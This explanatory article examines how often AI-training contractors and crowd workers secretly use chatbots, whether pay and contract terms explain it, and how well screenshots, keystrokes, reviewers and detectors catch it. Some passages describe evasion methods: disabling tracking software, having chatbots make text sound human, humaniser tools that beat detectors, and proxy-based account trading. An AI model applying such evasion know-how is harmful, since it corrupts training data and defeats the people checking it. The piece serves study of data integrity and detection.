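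The 68% depends much more on the judging model. A human checker agreed with the model on a respectable 88 of 100 submissions. But the workers who had chatted during submissions had done so about 39 times each on average, and a single wrong "yes" is enough to misclassify an innocent worker as a user.

Even so, there is a large gap between how many workers used ChatGPT on studies and how many said they did. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, they alone would make up 43% of all workers, three or four times the share who said they had. Some may have lied, and others may have forgotten. The donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so a worker who asked ChatGPT about one of them in 2024 might not remember it.

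Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate falls from 1% to 0.4%. If AI trainers are similar, two projects of the same size could contain very different amounts of chatbot work depending on who joined, and two honest witnesses could disagree completely about how common it is.

### Why the estimates range from 1% to 84%

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap between three in ten and one in a hundred. Prolific studies include plenty of multiple-choice questions and quick judgements, where opening ChatGPT would take longer than answering. Summarising a medical abstract takes several minutes of reading and writing. Sehgal and colleagues also consider their 1% compatible with high rates on particular tasks. They found no upward trend over more than three years, so better chatbots alone did not make the practice more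 common among these workers.

Surveys with written answers fall in between. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. They looked for people who had pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answers, then checked each suspicious answer against the keystrokes by hand. About 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter them. Some of that text may have come from another person instead of a chatbot.

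The platform can matter even more than the task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting looked like chatbot use. On Prolific they flagged four of 50 participants (8%), none of whom admitted using AI. On Mechanical Turk they flagged 84%. Participants on both platforms had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating did not guarantee that someone would answer without AI. But 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. The 84% figure comes from a platform with a fraud problem and can't be generalized to crowd workers elsewhere.

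Fully automated respondents, with no worker involved, are a separate problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that looked for them at several survey companies. At one company, about 16% of 400 responses looked as though a chatbot might have completed them.

Researchers who buy crowd work have also noticed chatbot use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen LLM use in their data, and the share rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

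The 44% is the share of researchers who found at least one suspicious answer, not the rate of chatbot use. It therefore rises with the amount of data each researcher has collected. If 1% of answers were machine-made, 45% of data sets with 60 answers would contain at least one. Researchers also mostly judged answers by style or speed, so some of their suspicions would have been wrong, and they would have missed well-disguised cases.

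### Whether AI trainers are different

AI trainers have more to lose than crowd workers. Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the submissions in which ChatGPT had helped, and they paid for all 60 completed submissions in which the chat itself contained an instruction not to use AI. A trainer caught doing the same for Mercor would lose her place on the project. Training work may also pay better. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour, while International Business Times reports that some OpenAI assignments pay more than $50. Some training tasks are also hard to hand to a chatbot. It can suggest a question meant to defeat another model, but the trainer still has to find one that works and know the right answer.

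There are also good reasons to expect more chatbot use among trainers. Writing an example answer or a fictional case file can take hours, and it is much more like summarising a medical abstract than ticking boxes in a survey. On Prolific, assistance was more common in longer and in better-paid submissions. It was also more common among heavy users of ChatGPT, and AI trainers work with chatbots as part of their job.

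Education probably doesn't make trainers less likely to use chatbots. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, found that 84% of the American data annotators it surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree. In the survey where 34% of participants reported using LLMs, those with a college education were more likely to do so, according to Zulkey.

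The rate for writing projects is probably above 1%, because the nature of the work seems a better guide than the platform average. Whether it is nearer 5% or 30% depends on how well monitoring deters people, and the crowd-work studies aren't enough to determine that. Chatbot use in rating projects is harder to guess. A single rating takes less effort than an essay, so a chatbot saves less work, but raters who must also write a justification have more reason to use one. On Prolific, about half of the chatbot-assisted submissions included help with a choice, a rating or some other closed-ended answer.

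### Documents from Scale AI

The most detailed evidence from inside a vendor is older. In 2025 Inc. magazine reported on internal Scale AI documents about Bulba Experts, a programme that supplied training data to Google. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, retells the report. The programme was supposed to employ specialists, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with spam, which the documents define as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

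Those "thought processes" may well be reasoning traces, in which case some contributors were using one model to generate the reasoning that would train another. The company received enough AI-generated text that it advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a detection tool.

A former manager who reviewed work on Scale AI's platform Remotasks told Inc. that the company once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, who spammed all of the tasks. Former contractors also said that many spammers got paid, and that some of those caught came back by disguising their location. Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

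Because the company wrote these documents for its own use, they are better evidence than anonymous confessions would be that chatbot outsourcing was a problem for a vendor. But they don't give a rate. The figure of 800 people is one manager's recollection, without the size of the programme or the number of submissions those people made, and the definition of spam includes gibberish and wrong answers as well as chatbot text. Spam that Scale AI removed also never reached Google. The same manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients asked for, so a vendor that verifies its experts today might have far less chatbot outsourcing.

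Later evidence has the same gap. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 of Scale AI's working documents open to anyone with the link. Some labelled workers as cheating, which could mean chatbot use, a borrowed account or something else.

Vendors could produce a figure, since they know how many people they remove for using AI. Counting suspicious screenshots would be less reliable, because an open ChatGPT tab doesn't prove that a worker used it for the task. Bob, the former Outlier team leader, said some workers had ChatGPT open in another tab or minimised, according to HuffPost Greece. Matching trainers' chat histories with their submissions, as Sehgal and colleagues did on Prolific, would be a stronger test, but trainers who risk dismissal would have little reason to volunteer.

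## Whether low pay and short contracts explain it

Alice blames the companies. According to HuffPost Greece, she says they pay struggling people starvation wages, employ them as briefly as possible and drop them without warning when a project ends. She argues that if they want good data, they should offer good contracts. New Scientist argues more mildly that low pay and the lack of full-time contracts can give workers a reason to take shortcuts, according to a passage that a commenter copied into Infrapink's forum thread.

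Reporters have found plenty of evidence that many trainers work under bad conditions, but much less that the conditions are why they use chatbots.

### What trainers earn

Pay varies widely. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes people who make about $4 an hour once they count their unpaid time. It draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors.

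| Work | Reported hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys, advertised in October 2026 | $400 | PYMNTS |
| One Project Lily rater in North America, 2026 | Over $50 | The Insider |
| Tagging Instagram videos through Mercor, 2025 | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |
| Rating Google's AI for GlobalLogic in the US, 2025 | From $16, or $21 for "super raters" | Casilli |
| A California journalist on Outlier | $17 to $20 on most projects | Nieman Lab |
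| A student in Britain on Outlier, from December 2024 | $15, or about $11 counting unpaid training | AlgorithmWatch |
| A worker in Germany on Outlier | $7 counting unpaid time | AlgorithmWatch |
| A worker in the US on Outlier | Under $5 counting unpaid time | AlgorithmWatch |
| A worker in Portugal on Outlier | About $4 counting unpaid time | AlgorithmWatch |

The last three figures are individual workers' estimates, not national averages, but they show how far take-home pay can fall below the advertised rate. The student in Britain, whom AlgorithmWatch calls John, did 36 hours of paid work over three months and 12 hours of unpaid training. At $15 an hour, he earned at most $540 for those 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour, which was below the British minimum wage. He also spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened. Some of Outlier's British advertisements offer less than the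 minimum wage and warn that introductory work and overtime may pay even less.

Outlier also pays its full hourly rate only up to a time limit on each task. A worker who needs longer can give up the task or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, a worker who also runs out of overtime gets nothing. A teacher in the United States spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other, and stood to earn nothing for the task when time ran out.

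Other platforms pay only for tasks they accept. Mindrift, a subsidiary of the data company Toloka, pays for each accurately completed task, according to Arends and Cleary's 2025 investigation for the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* explains that people who write questions to defeat a model may also lose an hour's pay if the model gets the answer quickly, because the question then counts as too easy.

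### Projects that stop and queues that stay empty

Katya, the former journalist who joined Mercor, had worked on her first project for two days when it stopped. Mercor cancelled it a few days later, while she was counting on the money for an apartment deposit. Her third project was nearly the same job, but it paid $8 an hour less and she also had to find requests the model would fail, in the same amount of time. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said demands rose and pay fell as projects went on.

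In November 2025 Mercor ended the Instagram project, although it had told the workers it would last until the end of the year. It then offered them the same job for $16 an hour instead of $21. That was below California's minimum wage, but people there kept working because they needed the money. A Mercor spokesperson told Business Insider that the company is open about the work being temporary and project-based. In the screenwriter's essay that Longreads excerpts, Mercor also says it tries to give as much notice as possible.

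Having a contract doesn't guarantee work, either. Mindrift posted more than 5,770 job advertisements in four months of 2025, using only 238 different titles. Arends and Cleary found that many people waited weeks or months for a task after joining. Vendors have little reason to recruit fewer people, because idle contractors cost them nothing and a client may suddenly want fifty cybersecurity experts.

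Some trainers are paid well. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Of the four journalists the Reuters Institute interviewed, the two with salaried training jobs earned more than they had in journalism, while the two who worked by the hour or by the task usually earned less.

Workers have taken some of these complaints to court. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier contractor, sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleging that the company had promised $25 an hour and paid only part of it. Another former worker sued a month later over overtime and rest periods. Dzieza reports that Scale AI is settling, and that Mercor faced three class actions within six months. The plaintiffs say Mercor controls its contractors so closely that the law should treat them as employees. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reports a similar case from July 2026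 on behalf of thousands of college students and others.

Complaining also carries risks. GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people from its work on Google's Gemini after several had complained about pay differences, according to an AFP report excerpted in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*.

### What a worker stands to gain and lose

A worker who is tempted to give a task to a chatbot can compare what she would gain with what she would risk. The chatbot pays if:

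value of the time saved > chance of getting caught × value of the work she would lose

Suppose a chatbot saves a trainer 24 minutes on a task, which is worth $6 at $15 an hour. If getting caught would lose her another $300 of work from the project, she breaks even at a 2% chance per task, and any higher chance should deter her. If it would lose her $3,000, she breaks even at 0.2%.

Raising her pay doesn't change these thresholds. At $30 an hour the 24 minutes are worth $12, but the remaining work also doubles in value, from $300 to $600, so she still breaks even at 2%. In this version of the sum, the thresholds depend on how many hours of work she has left. This supports Alice's complaint about short contracts more than her complaint about wages.

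Pay starts to matter once the worker could get another job. Suppose she could immediately get one in a café for $12 an hour. Losing 20 hours of training work at $15 would then cost her $3 an hour, or $60 in total, and the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 10% to deter her. Doubling her training pay to $30 lowers that threshold to about 3%. Keeping her pay at $15 but giving her 200 hours of work instead of 20 lowers it to 1%. Pay deters cheating when it is higher than what the worker could earn elsewhere, and economists call such pay an efficiency wage.

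Real workers can't make this calculation precisely because they don't know how likely they are to get caught or how long the project will last. Alice thinks careful users run almost no risk, so even a very good contract would probably do little to stop her. A worker may also lose money she has already earned. Mindrift blocked a Nigerian trainer's account for breaking a rule it never identified, and she never received the roughly $140 in it.

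#### Hourly pay and target times

By contrast, a trainer on hourly pay who finishes 24 minutes early and stops the clock earns $6 less. She gains only if she can start another paid task or leaves the clock running while the chatbot works. Hourly pay with honest timekeeping should therefore discourage trainers from using chatbots to do their work.

Target times can stop better pay and longer contracts from discouraging chatbot use. Mercor tracks many of its contractors' hours, and its managers threaten to remove people who work too slowly. Suppose a contractor has a 5% chance of being dismissed for slowness if she does a task herself, and a 2% chance of being dismissed for cheating if she uses a chatbot to finish on time. She would lose the same job either way, so the chatbot is the safer choice whether the job pays $16 an hour or $60. Higher pay or a longer project would only make her more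 anxious to avoid dismissal.

One of Dzieza's interviewees, a retail expert, seems to have been in this position. Her task was to invent requests for inventory dashboards that a model couldn't build. Mercor cut her target time from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, the tracking software, and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to rework her prompt so that the model would fail. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

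Her account is the most direct one of worsening conditions leading a trainer to use a chatbot, because she describes a specific change and what she did in response. But Chris, a television writer on other Mercor projects, was also afraid of missing his targets. Like her, he switched off Insightful, but he then read the instructions off the clock and worked for free when he ran over. Time pressure may explain why they both broke the timekeeping rules, but it doesn't explain why only she turned to a chatbot.

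### Other reasons for using a chatbot

Well-paid trainers may also use chatbots. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox about dismissals on OpenAI projects worked for Mercor, which also supplies Project Lily. One reviewer called the work on Project Lily "very rote", and Tom's Hardware puts the pay at over $50 an hour. If the dismissed contractors earned a similar rate, low pay was not their reason for using chatbots. However, Cox doesn't give their pay, and nobody has shown that they worked on Project Lily.

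In the Prolific chat histories, workers used ChatGPT more often in better-paid studies, which is evidence against a simple link between low pay and chatbot use. Studies that pay more may also be harder or involve more writing, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of pay.

Carol was afraid of making mistakes because they could cost her the income. A worker who could make a few errors without losing the job would have less need of a chatbot to check for them. Her account therefore somewhat supports Alice's argument about contracts, although it doesn't show whether a higher wage would have helped.

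The contractor with the termination letter described the work as joyless and spoke of needing "a little boost". Boredom could make even someone on a good salary hand a task to a chatbot. It can also make people leave. Bisma Farooq, an Indian journalist who labelled data for Invisible Technologies, told the Reuters Institute that the work dulled her creativity and thinking. She stopped doing it, though she remains registered. She also had journalism to go back to, which usually paid better.

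Alice's own explanation should be treated with some caution, because people who break a rule often prefer a reason that blames somebody else. She may sincerely believe it and still have started using a chatbot because it was easy. Bad treatment could still matter by making cheating feel fair. The calculation does not include guilt, which makes using a chatbot less appealing, and Alice says she feels none.

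On balance, the evidence is stronger for insecure work and shrinking target times as causes than for low hourly pay. Carol and the retail expert mention them, and in the calculation they can outweigh a pay rise. But this judgement rests on a handful of people, all of whom had reasons to describe themselves sympathetically.

### Accounts for sale

Differences in pay between countries have created another way to cheat. Outlier sets rates by what is customary in each country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth more than one in India. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch's reporters went undercover in the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts.

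The reporters posed as a man in Spain called Bartolome and talked to a contact with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. The contact used a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home, in this case one in Spain. Outlier sent its verification message to Bartolome's Spanish phone and asked for his photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. The contact had said he got ten such accounts ready for work every day.

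The reporters then tried to buy an account. They paid $70, then another $30 for a supposed "fraud extension", and the seller demanded $50 more without handing anything over. Some sellers are therefore scamming buyers, so we can't use the advertisements to work out how many borrowed accounts are in use.

In a third test, the reporters used the name Tudor and offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer with them. One said the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him 50%, and another sent screenshots and the address of the Italian proxy he used. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts, but it didn't say whether it can be certain who does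 the work.

A borrowed account can therefore pass the identity check even if the person using it lacks the owner's expertise and asks ChatGPT instead. However, AlgorithmWatch doesn't report that any of the people it contacted used chatbots.

Account trading also weakens the threat of dismissal. Suppose a worker can replace a blocked account for $100 and keeps all of the $15 an hour it earns. Using a chatbot to save 24 minutes is still worth $6 to her, but getting caught now costs her only about $100, plus any unpaid earnings in the blocked account. Ignoring those unpaid earnings, she comes out ahead on average if the chance of getting caught is below 6%. For a worker who won't buy another account and would lose $3,000 in future earnings, the chance has to be below 0.2%.

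### How to tell the causes apart

Mercor may already have the data to test roughly whether low pay drives chatbot outsourcing. When it cut pay on the Instagram project from $21 to $16 an hour, the task stayed the same, and thousands of people did it at the lower rate. If low pay is a cause, those who worked at both rates should have outsourced more after the cut. But Mercor also removed the team leads and most of the Slack channels at that point, so a rise could reflect weaker supervision or anger. On the retail expert's project, Mercor could make a narrower comparison by checking whether the same people's work looked more machine-made when the target was three and a half hours than when it was eight.

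An experiment would be better. A vendor could randomly assign trainers on one project to different terms, changing one thing at a time, and measure chatbot use without relying on confessions. If doubling the pay made no difference but guaranteeing three months' work did, Alice would be right about contracts but wrong about wages. Letting some trainers correct their mistakes without penalty would test Carol's explanation. If chatbot use barely changed under any of these terms but fell when the tasks became more interesting, boredom would be the more likely cause.

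Comparing chatbot use between countries would be less informative, even though pay differs so much between them, because workers may use accounts from other countries. The vendor's records would list a Kenyan using an Italian account as an Italian on Italian pay, when he might keep only 40% of it.

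## How chatbot use is detected and discouraged in written work

Alice, the trainer who has ChatGPT complete her tasks, thinks companies can't stop people like her. In the extracts that Infrapink posted, she asks "what are you going to do?" about chatbot output that lacks the usual signs.

A vendor can take screenshots of the worker's screen, time the work, record her typing, have somebody read the text, or run it through an automatic detector. Each method catches some chatbot users but can also implicate a worker who did the task herself.

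### Screenshots, clocks and keystrokes

Bob, the former Outlier team leader, said he looked for chatbots in random screenshots taken by the tracking program Hubstaff. Hubstaff's help page for Outlier workers, which mentions the invitation links Outlier sends them, supports his account.

Random screenshots can catch chatbot use even when each one is unlikely to show it. Suppose the program takes a screenshot every ten minutes, and a worker has a chatbot on her screen for a fifth of her working time. Each screenshot has a 20% chance of showing the chatbot. After three hours and 18 screenshots, the chance that at least one shows it is about 98%.

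A screenshot can't show a chatbot on the worker's phone, and a chatbot on the worker's screen may have been answering an unrelated question. Someone also has to review the screenshots, and at six per hour of work, a thousand people working ten hours a week produce 60,000 every week.

Completion times are much easier to check. In their 2023 experiments on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues set a minimum time by assuming that nobody reads faster than 400 words a minute or types faster than 80. At those speeds, a 400-word abstract takes a minute to read and a 100-word summary takes 75 seconds to type, so anyone who finishes in under two and a quarter minutes almost certainly had help.

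A limit this generous rarely catches honest workers, but it misses most chatbot users. Among workers who faced no restrictions, the time limit and a trace of pasting from ChatGPT together identified 11% as chatbot users, while the researchers' text classifier estimated chatbot use at 28%. A tighter limit would catch more chatbot users, but also honest people who work quickly. Chatbot users can also get around a time limit by waiting before they submit.

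Keystroke records can show that a long answer arrived in a single paste. That is good evidence that the text came from somewhere else, but it doesn't show who or what wrote it. In the first Prolific study, about half of the workers copied and pasted, yet the classifier labeled many of their summaries as human-written. A worker who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves no paste in the record, and retyping takes a few minutes, compared with the hours the task would otherwise take.

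### What reviewers look for

On the OpenAI projects that Cox described, reviewers look for repetitive words, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work. An internal document tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. They must not use GPTZero or any other detector, because "they are not reliable". They must not tell workers why they suspect AI use, since that would make it easier to hide.

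Some readers detect chatbot writing much better than others. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to judge whether articles were written by humans or machines. The four who rarely used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing, caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. This was close to chance, yet they were confident in their answers. The five who often used chatbots for writing judged the same articles, caught 93% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 3 or 4% of the human ones.

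Those five read 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Individually they were less reliable. In the last batch, where the researchers had tried to make the machine text seem human, one of the five caught none of it and another wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles. A vendor that relies on a single reviewer may get much worse results than the panel did. The panel cost $10 per article, or $2 per reader.

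The experiment supports the advice to judge the overall pattern. One of the five experienced readers relied more than the others on words that chatbots overuse. When tested on articles from an unfamiliar chatbot, this reader missed a fifth of them and wrongly flagged nine of the 30 articles written by people. The inexperienced readers tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI.

Professional readers without this kind of experience seem to fall in between. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American university to judge 100 application essays. Given one human-written and one AI-written essay, the officers would have found the AI-written one more suspicious about 70% of the time. About a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written were human-written according to GPTZero, whose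 labels served as the correct answers in this test.

AI trainers read chatbot prose all day, so their reviewers may be closer to the experienced freelancers than to the admissions officers in their ability to detect it, but no published study has tested the reviewers.

### Automatic detectors

Commercial detectors typically work like the classifier in the Prolific studies, scoring each text and flagging those above a threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer honest writers are wrongly flagged, but more machine-written text goes undetected.

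The reviewers' document would have been right about detectors in 2023, when GPTZero did badly on ChatGPT's medical summaries. Detectors have done much better in newer tests on passages of a few hundred words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on matching versions written by four chatbots. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of the same detectors on 495 human passages and on text from three leading models.

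| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged, Jabarian and Imas | Human text wrongly flagged, Epoch AI | Ordinary chatbot text missed, Epoch AI | Chatbot text imitating an author missed, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some in other use. Even if its true error rate were 0.6%, it would classify all 495 passages correctly about one time in twenty. The true rate could be somewhat higher than that, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author, and a detector that classifies one of them correctly will probably classify the others correctly too.

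Accuracy varies widely between detectors. Jabarian and Imas also tested a free detector based on an older language model, and it flagged 95% of the human texts as AI-written at the same threshold. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports an accuracy of 98% for Pangram, 91% for GPTZero and 90% for Originality.ai.

Two good detectors can also disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human, but only ten of the second as AI. The true authorship is unknown, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

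#### How far Alice is right

Chatbot text is harder to detect when it lacks the usual signs, as the table shows. When chatbots imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10 to 18% of the passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Some rewriting software evades detection much more often. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) put machine-written abstracts through software sold to disguise such text, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4%. They didn't check whether the abstracts were still accurate, which a vendor's reviewers presumably would. Jabarian and Imas had tried a different program a year earlier, and Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer texts.

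Alice is right that a careful user can beat a detector, but probably wrong that only the sloppiest get caught. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors caught most of the text even when the chatbot had an author's style to copy. A trainer also has to avoid detection repeatedly. If a detector misses a quarter of her texts at random, it will miss five in a row about one time in a thousand. But the misses may not be random, because a disguise that works once may well keep working.

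#### Short and edited texts

Detectors are less reliable on the short critiques that raters write. Jabarian and Imas found that, on passages under 50 words, GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of human-written reviews and Pangram about 2%, while Originality.ai gave no score for some passages.

Detectors can also flag text that a person wrote and a chatbot edited. Karr and colleagues had a chatbot improve the prose of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero had flagged any of the originals, but after the editing Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after editing were 80% and 49%. The chatbot could rewrite sentences freely, so this was heavier editing than a grammar check. Still, a scientist who did the research and wrote the first draft could get the same flag as someone who had a chatbot write everything.

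A ban on detectors therefore makes some sense for reviewers who mostly read short comments, although "not reliable" is too sweeping a description of detectors in 2026. OpenAI or its vendors may also want to keep reviewers from pasting users' conversations into outside websites, though Cox doesn't report that as a reason. The ban applies only to reviewers, so Mercor's tools for catching misuse could include detectors that the company runs itself.

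### What mistakes cost

Wrongly flagging workers as chatbot users distorts the estimate in a prevalence study, and when a vendor does it, those workers can lose their income. Suppose a vendor checks 10,000 workers with a method that catches 80% of chatbot users and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| Share of workers who use chatbots | Users flagged | Innocent workers flagged | Innocent share of all those flagged |
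|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 140 | 6% |
| 5% | 400 | 190 | 32% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 71% |

If 30% of trainers use chatbots, nearly every flag is correct, but a vendor that dismissed everyone it flagged would still dismiss 140 people unfairly. If 5% do, almost a third of those dismissed would be innocent. Outsiders can't tell which rate applies to a given vendor, and the vendor may not know either.

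With a detector whose false positive rate is 0.1%, the vendor in the second row would flag about ten innocent workers instead of 190. Adding a second check to the original detector also helps. If it confirms 80% of the flagged chatbot users and clears 90% of the flagged innocent workers, 320 users and 19 innocent workers remain flagged. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A detector and a human reader might both flag the same stiff, formulaic writer, so a paste record or a conversation about the work would be a more useful second check than another opinion on the style.

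These figures apply to a worker who is checked once, but a trainer may submit hundreds of texts. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them at random, someone who submits 200 has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. A vendor that dismissed people at the first flag would lose many good trainers. Waiting for three flags would reduce the chance of a wrongful dismissal to about 0.1%, but it wouldn't protect someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, because the detector would keep wrongly flagging her work.

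#### People writing in a second language

Non-native English writers have had particular reason to worry about AI detectors. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes a test in which early detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English students. It also reports that OpenAI had held back a detector of its own, partly because it might harm such writers.

False accusations now seem less common for plain human text in English. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT, when any flag was almost certainly a mistake. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no sign of higher error rates for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Applicants to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than many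 trainers do, so the result may not fully apply to trainers.

Detectors are riskier to use on other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports false positive rates of 8% for Originality.ai and 38% for ZeroGPT, the tool that Scale AI once advised its supervisors to use. A vendor that screened Arabic work with ZeroGPT could wrongly accuse more than a third of its honest writers.

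Non-native writers also have more reason to improve their English with AI. The Polish chemist who translates her own comments would probably set off a detector more often than a native speaker who types hers directly. She would also be easier to catch than a user who deliberately disguised a whole chatbot answer. Karr and colleagues consider this the main argument against punishing people on a detector score alone.

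#### A chance to answer

Gizmodo has reported on freelance writers who lost jobs because detectors wrongly flagged their work as chatbot-written. A trainer who is wrongly accused may have little chance to defend herself. On the OpenAI projects, the reviewer can't tell her what looked wrong, so she can't explain a suspicious paste.

The published rules of several companies offer an accused worker few assurances. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* list removal from tasks and disabled accounts as penalties for violations. The *Community Guidelines* of Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, say it will try to notify workers before changing their earnings or account status, but they allow immediate action when somebody has violated a policy, so an accused worker would have no assurance of notice.

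The jobs platform Handshake, which also recruits AI trainers, has more specific rules. Its *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* requires trainers to keep their notes and drafts for at least 90 days after delivery. If Handshake believes that a trainer used an LLM, it suspends all payment for that work and "may" give her an opportunity to show that she didn't. If it then decides against her, it rejects the work, pays nothing for the time she spent on it and may remove her from the project.

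It is sensible to ask for drafts, because an honest writer usually has them. They aren't conclusive, since a chatbot can write them too, and a rater who clicks a score and types two sentences may have none. Karr and colleagues suggest looking at revision histories and asking the author to explain the work. A vendor could also give the worker a similar task on a video call. That might take an hour, which seems reasonable before ending a contract worth thousands of dollars.

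### Asking people not to

Preventing chatbot use would spare vendors many of these decisions. The best experiment on how to prevent it dates from July 2023, which is old for this field. In their second round on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly divided the 720 workers among nine versions of the summarising task.

The versions combined three kinds of request with three kinds of hurdle. Some workers got no request about AI, some read that the researchers wanted human-generated answers in the worker's own words, and some read that they must not use ChatGPT and that the researchers would be monitoring them. The hurdle was either nothing, an abstract shown as an image so that nobody could copy its text, or a page that disabled copying and pasting. The classifier produced these estimates of chatbot use:

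| Request | No hurdle | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct ban combined with either hurdle cut estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. The polite request alone had little effect. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences between neighbouring figures don't mean much, but the drop from the top left of the table to the bottom right is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

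The ban may also have made people less honest about using AI. Among those who faced no hurdle, 16% admitted using it when they hadn't been asked to avoid it, but only 3% did after the direct ban, although the classifier's estimate of AI use was nearly the same. In the groups that couldn't paste, admissions rose after the ban, so the drop could be due to chance.

Disabling paste removed one of the best ways to spot a chatbot user. In the group with both the ban and disabled pasting, the strict signs based on timing and pasting identified nobody, but the classifier's estimate of chatbot use was still 16%.

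The experiment also found a drop in quality. The researchers had marked the words in each abstract that carried its essential facts, such as who took part, what treatment they got and what happened. Among summaries that the classifier labelled as human, those by workers under the direct ban kept 6.2% fewer of these words. Some people who would otherwise have used ChatGPT may have written hasty summaries themselves, or the warning may have made others nervous about reusing the abstract's wording. A vendor that successfully bans chatbots may therefore get more human work, but of slightly lower quality.

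Both hurdles are lower now. Chatbots can read images, and some tools work on selected text without copying. But an AI trainer could lose her income, whereas the Prolific workers risked little. The threat has to be believable to work. The university that Isley and colleagues studied made applicants sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI, but it never ran their essays through a detector. In the 2025 admissions cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that AI had probably written.

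#### What researchers do

Researchers who hire crowd workers use many of the same methods as vendors. In a 2026 survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers reported seeing LLM use in their own data. When asked how they had noticed it, 28 mentioned a style typical of AI and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Fourteen had noticed that several workers gave very similar answers, and 13 recognised text that closely resembled known chatbot output. Only five used automatic detectors.

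A promising way for vendors to detect chatbot use is to give their own tasks to popular chatbots and check whether trainers submit similar answers. This works best on open-ended writing, because two people working independently are unlikely to invent the same details, such as the same mining company. Similarity is weaker evidence on factual questions, where two honest chemists may give the same correct answer in much the same words.

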